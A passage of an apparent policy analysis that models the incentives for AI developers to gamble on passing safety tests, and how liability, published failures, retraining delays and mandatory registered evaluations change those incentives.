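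These models leave out several things that would change the numbers, including what happens after an unsafe release. If the developer expects to pay a penalty *L* with probability *d*, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, a pass is worth only *B* − *dL*. To make a 5% test unprofitable at a cost of $1 million, the expected penalty would have to be at least $980 million. If the chance of getting caught is even, the penalty itself would have to be almost $2 billion. Liability works less well for the worst harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

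If failures are public, reputation could matter before release too. If a published failure costs the developer $50 million in lost confidence, the unsafe developer's expected gain from a 5% attempt falls from $49 million to $1.5 million. A developer whose model passes 96% of the time would expect to lose only $2 million from published failures. Publishing failures therefore deters unsafe developers much more than safe ones, which partly answers the worry that publication would discourage testing.

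The $1 billion figure may also be too high. It is based on a failed model being worth nothing, but the developer can usually retrain the model and try again. If failing causes a delay that costs $20 million, a pass is worth only that much, and a 5% test is already strict enough to make a deliberate gamble unprofitable. In a close race with competitors, a delay could cost far more. Developers are also often unsure whether their models are safe, so the test needs a low error rate to catch honest mistakes as well as to deter gamblers.

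Both models assume that a developer can't earn the reward without passing. The FDA enforces this in medicine. The AI companies' agreements with assessors don't make a release depend on a registered test, so a developer that expects to fail can decline to take one. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. For a stopping rule to deter anyone, a government, insurer or large customer would also have to refuse models without a registered pass.
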